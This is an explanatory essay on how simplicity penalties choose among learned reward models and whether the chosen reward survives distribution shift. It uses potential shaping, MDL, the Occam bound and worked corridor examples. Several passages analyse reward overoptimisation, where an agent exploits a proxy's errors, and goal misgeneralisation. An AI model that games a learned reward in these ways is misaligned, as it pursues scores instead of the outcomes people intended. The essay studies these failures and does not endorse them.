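# Simplicity regularisation of learned reward models and robustness under distribution shift

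## Reward models, description length and distribution shift

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to make the total of those numbers large. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or changing lanes considerately, nobody can write the rule by hand, so engineers often learn it from human data. The learned rule is called a reward model. Many reward functions fit any set of human data equally well, so a learning method needs a way to choose among them. Simplicity regularisation chooses by adding a penalty to training that grows with the complexity of the reward function. It is an open question whether the simplest reward function that fits the data is the one people meant, and whether it remains so when the agent's surroundings change.

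### Learning a reward from people

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the dynamics. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each transition, and the return of a whole run is the discounted sum

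G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the dynamics do nothing but append it. Most work on language models goes further and treats the whole answer y to a prompt x as one action with reward r(x, y).

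The intended reward expresses what the designers or users want. A proxy reward agrees with it on most or all of the training data but differs elsewhere. An agent that follows the proxy's best policy may lose some of the intended return, and that loss is its regret.

Demonstrations are one source of data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour of someone assumed to pursue it, which requires a model of how people turn goals into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists three standard models. The simplest assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes, but the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, so serious errors are rarer than minor ones. The third, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that the demonstrator seeks reward but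 also keeps behaviour as random as possible. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections, because the consequences of missing a connection would be so bad.

The other source is comparisons. In preference learning an annotator sees two behaviours, or two answers to one prompt, and picks the better. The usual assumption about these picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write with an explicit noise scale β:

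P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β))

With β = 1, equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training then searches for the reward that makes the recorded picks most probable, by minimising the loss

loss(r) = −Σ log P(winner preferred to loser)

over all pairs. In the most common design for language models, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, r is itself a language model with a small extra output layer that produces one number. Developers use that number to select training data, to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, or to rank candidate answers before showing one.

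### Why many rewards fit

Take a corridor of three cells. The agent starts in cell 1 and has two buttons, left and right. Pressing left in cell 1 only bumps the wall, and the run ends when the agent enters cell 3, where a charger stands. Every demonstration shows two presses of the right button. With γ = 0.9, each of these rewards makes that the best behaviour:

- The charger reward pays 1 for entering cell 3 and nothing otherwise.
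- The stepping-stone reward pays 0.9 for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, −1 for moving back, and nothing at all for reaching the charger.
- The button reward pays 1 for each press of right and −1 for each press of left.

Demonstrations in this corridor are not enough to distinguish the three rewards. A well-chosen comparison could distinguish the button reward from the other two, for instance a comparison of two equally slow runs, one of which bumps the wall more often. No comparison of complete runs can distinguish the charger reward from the stepping-stone reward, because the two give the same return on every run.

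The reason is a transformation known as potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, with value zero where a run ends, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Summing these extra terms along a run cancels each γΦ(s′) against the −Φ(s) of the next step and leaves only −Φ(s₀). The return of every run from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same. A potential of 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere turns the charger reward into the stepping-stone reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, since it scales all returns equally.

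More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and a second transformation that matters when the dynamics change. Comparisons can determine much more. If annotators compared every possible fragment of behaviour and their errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, only the reward of impossible transitions would remain undetermined. Noisy comparisons carry more information than noiseless ones, because the error rate reveals how large a difference in reward is, which a perfect ranking does not. Real annotators judge only a small sample and their errors do not follow the formula exactly, so this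 result is an upper bound on what comparisons can determine in practice.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under each of the three standard models of behaviour, any reward that fits the demonstrations is good enough in the environment that produced them, so ambiguity alone does no harm there. They also show that no comparable guarantee holds for a new environment.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Choosing the simplest reward that fits the data requires a measure of simplicity. The most general one is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Grünwald illustrates it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter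 than the sequence itself.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. No algorithm can compute K in general, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which programs ever halt. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that K can only be approximated from above. One can run more and more programs and keep the shortest that has worked so far, but never learn whether a shorter one exists.

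The other defect is that K depends on the programming language. An invariance theorem shows that the values of K in any two general-purpose languages never differ by more than a fixed constant, essentially the length of a program in one that simulates the other. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as its example and notes that the constant may be large, though it is irrelevant for long enough strings. It can matter for a rule as short as "1 for reaching the charger". *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language in which any chosen string has a very short program, and the same method works for any chosen reward. So "the simplest reward" is undefined until someone chooses a language, and for short rewards that choice can determine which one counts as simplest.

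Simplicity also has to be traded against fit, since the simplest reward of all pays zero for everything. The two-part code makes the trade by choosing the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data D once H is known. Grünwald uses curve fitting to show the balance. A high-degree polynomial through every point costs many bits for its coefficients and none for errors, while a straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors to record. The minimum usually lies in between.

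Minimising this sum is equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis by Bayes's rule under a simplicity prior. If H assigns the data probability P(D|H), the best code for the data has length −log₂ P(D|H). A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−L(H)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The most probable hypothesis given the data then maximises P(D|H) · 2^(−L(H)), and the negative base-2 logarithm of that product is L(D|H) + L(H). Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use K in place of L. They find that minimising K(H) + K(D|H) agrees with Bayesian reasoning under a universal simplicity prior when the data look random relative to the chosen hypothesis, meaning that it leaves no further pattern in them to compress.

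For a reward model the fit term is already in place. The Bradley–Terry loss, with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits needed to record the annotators' picks given the reward. Adding a complexity term C(r) yields the general recipe:

minimise loss(r) + λ · C(r)

When C(r) is the description length and λ = 1, this is the two-part code, and a larger λ amounts to a steeper prior. In ordinary statistics the prior matters less as data accumulate, because the loss grows with every observation and the penalty does not. But when rewards fit equally well by construction, as the charger reward and its shaped version do, their losses stay equal however much data arrives, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

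Grünwald defends the preference for simple hypotheses as a strategy for small samples, not as a belief that they are more likely to be true. He argues that a simple curve fitted to few points will predict new points about as well as it fitted the old ones, even when the truth is very complicated. This defence covers only new points from the same source. Standard learning theory has the same limit, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) state in *Statistical Learning Theory*, because it assumes that one fixed distribution produces both the training data and all the data the model receives later.

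### What stands in for description length

Neural networks rarely get a true description-length penalty. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same kind of tie in a related problem, learning reusable skills from recorded behaviour. Useless solutions, such as one skill per recording or one per time step, had likelihoods just as high as useful ones. A penalty on the bits needed to encode each recording as a sequence of skills steered training towards skills that helped on new tasks. The penalty did not include the length of the network itself, which the paper left to future work because it is hard to compute.

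Practical methods for rewards use more tractable stand-ins:

- Few non-zero weights: the reward depends on a handful of features or pays in a handful of states.
- Low rank: a large table of rewards is built from a few shared factors.
- A small automaton or program: the reward is a short piece of explicit logic.
- Few written criteria: a judge scores behaviour against a short checklist.
- Little information kept about the input: the model squeezes each input through a narrow internal summary before scoring it.
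- Small weights: training penalises the squared size of the network's parameters.

Some of these methods have a firm link to minimum description length theory. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) treats a broad class of penalised fits as description-length methods. In some circumstances this class includes the Lasso, a regression technique that sets most weights to zero.

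The stand-ins can disagree. In the corridor, the charger reward is non-zero on one transition, the stepping-stone reward on two and the button reward on all four, so a count of non-zero entries selects the charger reward. But if the model has a feature that equals 1 for a right press and −1 for a left press, the button reward also needs only one weight. The charger and button rewards then tie, so the designer's choice of features has removed the intended reward's advantage.

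### Three ways for the situation to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in. Three kinds affect learned rewards, and each places different requirements on the model.

The dynamics can change, for example if somebody rewires the corridor so that the right button moves the agent left. An agent that optimises the charger reward, or its shaped version, reaches the charger by pressing left twice. An agent that optimises the button reward keeps pressing right against the wall forever and gets a return of 10. This is the usual worry in robotics, where engineers learn a reward in a simulator whose physics only approximate the real machine's.

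Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever new dynamics differ from the old, a reward can fit the old data perfectly and still have any chosen expected values under the new dynamics. For example, suppose opening a door leads to a dry or a wet floor with equal probability, and the intended reward is 0 either way. A reward of +10 for dry and −10 for wet has the same average, so demonstrations cannot rule it out. In a building where the floor is always wet, that reward gives the same action a value of −10. The result requires rewards that may depend on the next state, and this particular freedom disappears if the designer lets them depend only on the current state and action. Where the result applies, the data guarantee nothing about the new environment, and the outcome depends on the learning method's own bias, such as a simplicity penalty.

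A reward model's inputs can change while the rules for judging them stay the same. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where users ask about new things, from response shift, where the prompts are as before but the answers come from a different source, such as a newer chatbot. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of both on a small reward model trained to judge English summaries, a task on which random guessing would score 50%. They produced the shifts by machine-translating the texts into French, Spanish and German.

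| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses hurt the reward model's performance far more than translating the prompts, and it also made the model overconfident. Translation is a crude kind of shift, and this was one model on one task, but the difference matters because training a chatbot changes its responses and not the prompts. Robustness also depends on which aspect of the input changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that have a separate scoring layer with implicit ones, which compute the reward from a language model's probabilities. The implicit models did worse than the others when the wording of responses changed, but as well or better when the subject changed.

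A reward model can fail when the distribution of its inputs changes because it has learned a spurious feature, a property that predicts the annotators' choices but is not part of what people want. For example, if better answers in the training data happen to be longer, a model that rewards length will do well on similar data but overrate padded answers.

The remaining kind of shift comes from optimisation. An agent trained on a reward model moves towards high-scoring answers, including ones unlike any the annotators saw, and some of these score highly only because the model is wrong about them. Overoptimisation occurs when raising the reward model's score further lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place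 of human annotators and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

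Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how far one can safely optimise against a learned reward model for a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K (here a limit, not Kolmogorov complexity), the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The sensible KL limit therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and doubling the gain requires raising that number to about its fourth power. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely.

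Their upper bound holds however one fits the proxy, but the proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data. Simplicity penalties rely on the opposite assumption, that one short rule covers both seen and unseen cases, so the bound does not settle whether they help.

Overoptimisation does not appear in every training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports on a judge whose confidence was calibrated on answers from four other language models and then frozen. During 100 steps of training a new model on maths-style answers with a known key, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. This is a mild test, because the run was short and the answers could be checked against a key.

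### The reward model and the agent's goal

A reward model provides a training signal, which is separate from the goal the trained agent comes to pursue. Training strengthens behaviour that scored well, without copying the reward function into the agent. Suppose an agent is trained on the charger reward, as intended, in the corridor before it is rewired. The agent may learn to head for the charger or to press right, and either habit earns a perfect score. If it learned to press right, it will fail after the rewiring even though the reward model was correct throughout. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. A penalty on the reward model's complexity acts only on the training signal. Which habit the agent learns depends on its own training and its network's biases.

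## What theory says about simple models under distribution shift

Whether a simplicity penalty selects the intended reward depends on how much longer that reward's description is than its rivals', and on how often the training data distinguish between them. A small example with invented numbers shows how these two factors trade off.

### A choice between two rewards

Suppose that a proxy reward takes 20 bits to describe and the intended reward 60, and that they disagree on 2% of comparisons. Annotators always pick the answer that the intended reward ranks higher. To keep the arithmetic short, let each reward predict the picks with a fixed error rate q in place of the Bradley–Terry formula. Recording the picks then takes

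H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per comparison. The intended reward makes no errors, so it costs nothing beyond its own description. The proxy is wrong 2% of the time, and H(0.02) = 0.02 × 5.644 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.141. After n comparisons the totals are:

- Proxy: 20 + 0.141n bits
- Intended: 60 bits

The proxy's total starts 40 bits shorter than the intended reward's, and each comparison reduces the difference by 0.141 bits. The intended reward therefore has the shorter total only after about 283 comparisons.

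Suppose annotators pick the wrong answer at random 5% of the time. The intended reward then errs on 5% of comparisons. The proxy errs on 5% of cases where the two rewards agree and 95% of cases where they disagree, so its overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.8%. Its extra code length per comparison falls to H(0.068) − H(0.05) = 0.358 − 0.286 = 0.072 bits, and the switch moves to about 556 comparisons. Both figures leave out the bits needed to encode the error rates.

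The number of comparisons needed before the switch depends heavily on how often the rewards disagree. Without noise, if they disagreed on 0.2% of comparisons, the switch would come after about 1,922 comparisons. If the designer sought out such cases and raised their share to 10%, 86 would be enough. A heavier penalty delays the switch, since λ = 2 doubles the proxy's initial advantage and so doubles the number of comparisons needed.

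If the training data contains no comparison on which the proxy and the intended reward disagree, both fit the data equally well, with or without noise, and more data of this kind does not reduce the proxy's 40-bit advantage in simplicity. A simplicity prior then makes the proxy 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as probable as the intended reward.

Enough distinguishing data always decides between two candidates, but a rich class of hypotheses is harder because some of them can fit the noise by chance. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) starts from Grünwald and Langford's proof that, in the worst case, the two-part code with λ = 1 does not reach the best available error rate on noisy yes-or-no labels, even with unlimited data. That suggests λ = 1 penalises complexity too little, and the paper works out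 the worst-case error in the limit for every λ and noise level. Noisy labels are therefore a reason to raise λ, although in the example a higher λ favours the proxy for longer.

### The Occam bound

The standard theoretical argument for short hypotheses is the Occam bound. Suppose a hypothesis with an L-bit description fits all n training examples, and the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from that distribution is at most

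(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives the usual proof. A hypothesis with error rate ε fits n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The proof assigns each hypothesis a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L), where L is the length of its codeword in bits. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the probability that any hypothesis with too high an error rate fits all the examples is at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ · 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the bound.

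With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 comparisons, a 20-bit reward that fits them all has an error rate of at most (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or 1.7%. For a 60-bit reward, the bound is (41.6 + 3.0)/1,000, or 4.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 1,686 comparisons for the 20-bit reward and 4,459 for the 60-bit one. So when both rewards fit the comparisons, the 20-bit proxy has the better guarantee.

That guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the examples. Comparisons that never occur under this distribution don't affect the error rate, so the proxy could fit all 1,000 comparisons, be wrong about every comparison in a new setting, and still satisfy the bound. If the shift is mild enough that no comparison becomes more than ten times as common as it was in training, the error rate can grow at most tenfold, so a bound of 1.7% becomes 17%. No such factor exists for comparisons that never occur under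 the training distribution.

Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it fits the training data and is shorter than the intended rule. In one of their examples, the intended rule accepts any string of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. If training covers every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that counts. The listing rule fits the training data perfectly but rejects every longer string it should accept.

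They also tested the idea on transformers, the usual architecture of language models, which learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One model read the whole transcript of its earlier steps, while a restricted model read only the subproblem it was working on. Both answered 99.6% of problems correctly when transcript lengths were in the upper half of the training range. On transcripts one and a half to two times as long as the training limit, the full-transcript model fell to 14.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit, while the restricted model stayed at 99.6%. Beyond five times the limit, the restricted model fell to 76.4% because some subproblems were longer than any in training.

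The full-transcript model could have represented the correct rule at little extra length. Yang and colleagues prove that if the rule it learns is shorter than the shortest rule that fits the training data using only the subproblem, it must answer some training subproblem incorrectly when shown that subproblem alone. If it answered them all correctly, it would itself be a rule that works from the subproblem alone, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such rule. This suggests removing irrelevant inputs before training a reward model, which requires the designer to know which inputs are irrelevant.

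### Short codes and simple models

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) disputes that the Occam bound proves that simple models generalise, even within one distribution. It argues that the guarantees of classical learning theory concern classes of models. If a class has low capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, then good performance in training is a reliable sign of good performance on new data. Modern neural networks can fit even random labels, so this result does not explain why they generalise. Many researchers instead say that training selects a simple network from the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects a single model's simplicity to generalisation in the way the classical results connect a class's low capacity to it.

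The Occam bound attaches a number to each hypothesis, but its proof depends only on how many hypotheses can have short codes, not on what those hypotheses are like. It therefore does not supply the missing theorem. At most 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, can have 20-bit codes. Somebody could assign those codes to a million convoluted rewards before seeing any data, and each would get the same guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about classes, noting that a small class made up entirely of complicated models keeps all the classical guarantees. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, but the class they form has infinite capacity.

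They make a similar argument about the more recent bounds for individual compressed networks. These bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions under a prior fixed in advance, which is an assumption about the problem. A companion review, *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), adds that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function and so has some simplicity bias. We therefore need to explain why a network's particular description language suits the task.

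A preference for simplicity may still be useful, but this argument implies that it needs support from outside the mathematics. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several sources of support: that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping; that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them; and that a given bias suits a given domain. For rewards, the support would have to be evidence that what people want has a shorter description, in the language of the reward model, than the proxies that fit the same comparisons. Sterkenburg and colleagues' paper concerns generalisation within one distribution, and generalising under a shift requires further assumptions.

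### A guarantee for the simplest fitting model

In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the needed assumption and prove what follows from it. In their setting, the inputs change between training and use, but the correct response to each input stays the same. Several parameter settings fit the training distribution equally well, and the paper's assumption is that the true one is the simplest of these according to a chosen complexity measure R. The learner minimises the average loss plus λR, as in training a penalised reward model. The paper studies the excess risk, which is the extra loss on the new distribution compared with the true model.

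In the constant-gap setting, every other model that fits the training data is more complex than the true one by at least a fixed amount Δ. The excess risk then shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. One part of this risk depends on how well the training inputs determine the parameters that matter under the new distribution. The other part scales as 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it.

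In the vanishing-gap setting, the fitting models may form a continuous surface, with some of them almost as simple as the true one. The theory instead requires that a fitting model whose complexity exceeds the true model's by a small amount Δ lie within a distance Δ^τ of the true model in parameter space, with τ at least 9. The excess risk then shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)), or about 1/n^0.93 for τ = 9. The condition is demanding. If it applied at Δ = 0.5, a fitting model with that much extra complexity would have to lie within 0.002 of the true one.

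The motivation came from an image generator for small pictures of circles that varied in background, colour and size. Ge and colleagues trained it on four of the eight combinations, and it drew the other four correctly. They then trained a small network to copy three numbers from input to output on four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly at the other four. For comparison, they trained networks to copy on the first four corners and do something else on the rest, such as return a random point or swap the corners around. These networks had larger weights. The result fits the assumption, but copying is about as simple as a task can be, and the researchers designed the wrong alternatives to be irregular and did not test a wrong rule shorter than copying.

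In the two-reward example with no distinguishing comparison, the assumption is false because the simplest fitting reward is the proxy. The same estimator then converges to the proxy, and more data makes this more certain. The theorems also require R to be smooth and convex, which allows a penalty on squared weights but rules out a count of bits. The value of λ in the constant-gap theorem depends on Δ, which a designer would not normally know. Ge and colleagues also note that the conditions fail when two different parameter settings have identical predictions and identical complexity. They expect that treating such settings as one model will fix this, but leave the proof to later work. Ordinary neural networks need this fix because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions or the complexity.

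### How the selected feature changes with the amount of data

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts which feature a neural network will rely on, given N examples, by treating the network as if it were a two-part code. It does not assume that the simplest fitting model is the right one. The expected total code length is the length of the model plus N times the average code length per label. Plotted against N, each candidate model's total is a straight line that starts at the model's length and rises faster the worse the model predicts. The predicted choice at each N is the model with the lowest line.

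The theory covers three kinds of model. A spurious model uses an easy feature that goes with the right label only in some environments. A robust model uses the feature that determines the label in every environment. A third model combines every available cue, including those that reveal which environment an example came from, so it predicts the training distribution best but may fail in a new environment. If the robust model takes longer to describe than the spurious one but predicts better, there is a minimum amount of data below which the learner chooses the spurious model. If the third model takes longer still to describe and predicts better still, there is also a maximum, above which the learner chooses the third model over the robust one.

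The two-reward example has such a window once the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern. Let them err on 5% of comparisons as before, and suppose a third reward of 360 bits reproduces every pick, mistakes included. The totals, in bits, are:

| Comparisons | Proxy | Intended | Annotators' pattern | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 89 | 360 | Proxy |
| 400 | 163 | 175 | 360 | Proxy |
| 800 | 307 | 289 | 360 | Intended |
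| 1,500 | 558 | 490 | 360 | Annotators' pattern |

The intended reward is shortest only between 556 and 1,047 comparisons. If the pattern of mistakes were easier to state, so that the third reward took 160 bits, the third reward would overtake the proxy at 391 comparisons and the intended reward would never be shortest. More data helps rule out the crude proxy, but it also favours the third reward, which fits the annotators' habitual mistakes. A formal result on inferring human goals shows that this difficulty is more general.

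Testing the theory on networks requires their description lengths, which Marty and colleagues estimate with prequential coding. A sender and a receiver begin with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that label. Both sides train on the label, use the updated network for the next one, and repeat. At the end, the receiver can rebuild the trained network without having received any weights. Early labels take more bits because the network still predicts badly. The network's estimated length is the total number of bits sent minus the number the final network would have needed for the same labels. For example, a network that guessed at chance on 40 yes-or-no labels, then predicted every label correctly with certainty, would have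 an estimated length of 40 bits. In practice, researchers retrain only at intervals, on blocks of growing size.

By this measure, a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples, so simplicity depends on the architecture, the training procedure and any pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data shortens the description of the robust model, so a learner needs fewer examples to reach it. This could matter a good deal for reward models, which usually start from a pretrained language model. If pretraining cut the intended reward in the noiseless example from 60 bits to 25 and left the proxy at 20, the learner would switch from the proxy to the intended reward after 36 comparisons instead of 283. But pretraining may also shorten the description of the proxy.

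Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give this estimate a firmer basis by showing that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected excess cost is an upper bound on a well-defined description length of the trained parameters. The condition behind the proof cannot be checked directly, so they tested its consequences on image classifiers. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the excess cost had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. An earlier measure of the information in a network's weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. The result supports prequential coding as a measure of complexity, but it is not evidence about distribution shift, because all the test images came from the same source as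 the training images.

In experiments by Marty and colleagues, small networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In the first set-up, the digit's shape determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Colour was quick to learn but left about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each label. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more.

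In the second set-up, random noise meant that shape predicted the label with at most 85% accuracy. Colour alone was useless because its relationship to the label reversed between two equally common environments. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image revealed the environment, and a network that memorised all 100 strip patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. The networks relied most on shape, the robust feature, at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they used the strips instead.

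Across different noise levels and numbers of patterns, the dataset size at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted size. This is strong evidence, but only for networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The prediction also relies on learning curves from the same kind of network, trained on one feature at a time. The experiment therefore shows that the difficulty of learning each feature separately predicts which one the network uses, but not that a measure of simplicity independent of the network would also predict this. Real networks also moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

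### Stronger and weaker simplicity biases in practice

If the right amount of simplicity depends on the task, changing a network's simplicity bias should help on some tasks and hurt on others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by redesigning the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and it biases networks towards smooth, simple functions. They used an outer training loop to search for the activation function that gave the best results on held-out data. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

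For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. When the task was changed to outputting the class number as a quantity for the same images, the new activation functions did clearly better and produced more complex networks. On 16 datasets of tabular records, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets. On 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as addition modulo a fixed number, one activation function optimised jointly on all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

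Complexity only partly explains accuracy. Teney and colleagues note that, on one image dataset, networks with old and new activation functions had equal complexity but different accuracy. A penalty that controls only the amount of complexity may therefore miss other properties that affect accuracy.

Their test of shortcuts is the closest to the problem of proxy rewards. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and both predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then chose a different activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. This function moved the network towards the photograph, although with enough training the network drifted back to the simpler feature. The validation images supplied the information about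 which feature was intended, much as distinguishing comparisons do in the two-reward example.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested larger networks, all versions of the image and text model CLIP. They strengthened the simplicity bias by smoothing the activation function, then fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10. On a newly collected test set with the same ten classes, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 90.2% to 92.3%. On wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, moderate smoothing raised a larger network's result on a standard score from 27.5 to 30.9, but with more smoothing it fell back to 27.8. A third network, which had a different design and already had a stronger simplicity bias, did best on the wildlife data when the researchers weakened that bias.

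These gains are real but modest, and most came with better accuracy on the original distribution. None of the tests involved a wrong rule that was known to be shorter than the right one and to fit the training data perfectly. The tests show that a simplicity bias can help under ordinary shifts in photographs, where researchers have spent decades tuning architectures to the data. Nobody has comparable grounds to expect an architecture to match human preferences.

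### From classifiers to rewards

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is a form of classification, so the switching points, the Occam bound and the competition between easy and hard features all apply directly to that step. When a reward model learns to favour longer answers, length plays the same role as colour in the digit experiments.

Overoptimisation makes reward models different from classifiers. A classifier's errors count in proportion to how often they occur, but optimising against a reward model selects for its overestimates, even rare ones. Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one answer in a thousand, which it scores above every good answer. Its error rate on randomly chosen answers is only 0.1%, but best-of-n sampling picks a bad answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

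Best-of-n can make no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the error rate can grow at most n-fold, as in the mild shift discussed with the Occam bound. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in bound. It can keep raising the probability of any answer that scores well, subject only to whatever limit on the KL divergence the designer sets. The theorems of Ge and colleagues do not cover this situation either, because they assume the new distribution is fixed in advance, while here the learned reward determines which answers the agent will produce.

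Chang and colleagues report the nearest evidence from classifiers. They attacked their fine-tuned networks with small pixel changes, using each network's own gradients to find changes that would cause mistakes. Under one widely used attack, the accuracy of the smoothed ResNet-50 fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. The same network, at the same setting, had gained two points on the newly collected images. Other gradient-based attacks mostly gave similar results, though some losses were smaller. An attack that rearranged pixels without using gradients gave mixed results, and one of the three networks withstood it best near its original setting.

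Adversarial attacks on images are only loosely comparable to reward optimisation. An attacker can change each image only slightly and looks for any mistake, while an agent can write anything and benefits only from mistakes in its favour. But both use the model's output to guide their search for inputs. A stronger preference for simplicity made the network more accurate on inputs that weren't chosen to fool it and less accurate on inputs that were, so a reward model that passes a test on the first kind of input may still fail once an agent optimises against it.

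## Why simplicity cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes

In the two-reward example, a reward that reproduced the annotators' habitual mistakes became the shortest explanation once there were enough comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem is general. People often act against their own goals, so anyone who infers a goal from behaviour must also decide which behaviour to count as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that neither the behaviour nor a preference for short descriptions can settle this.

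### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

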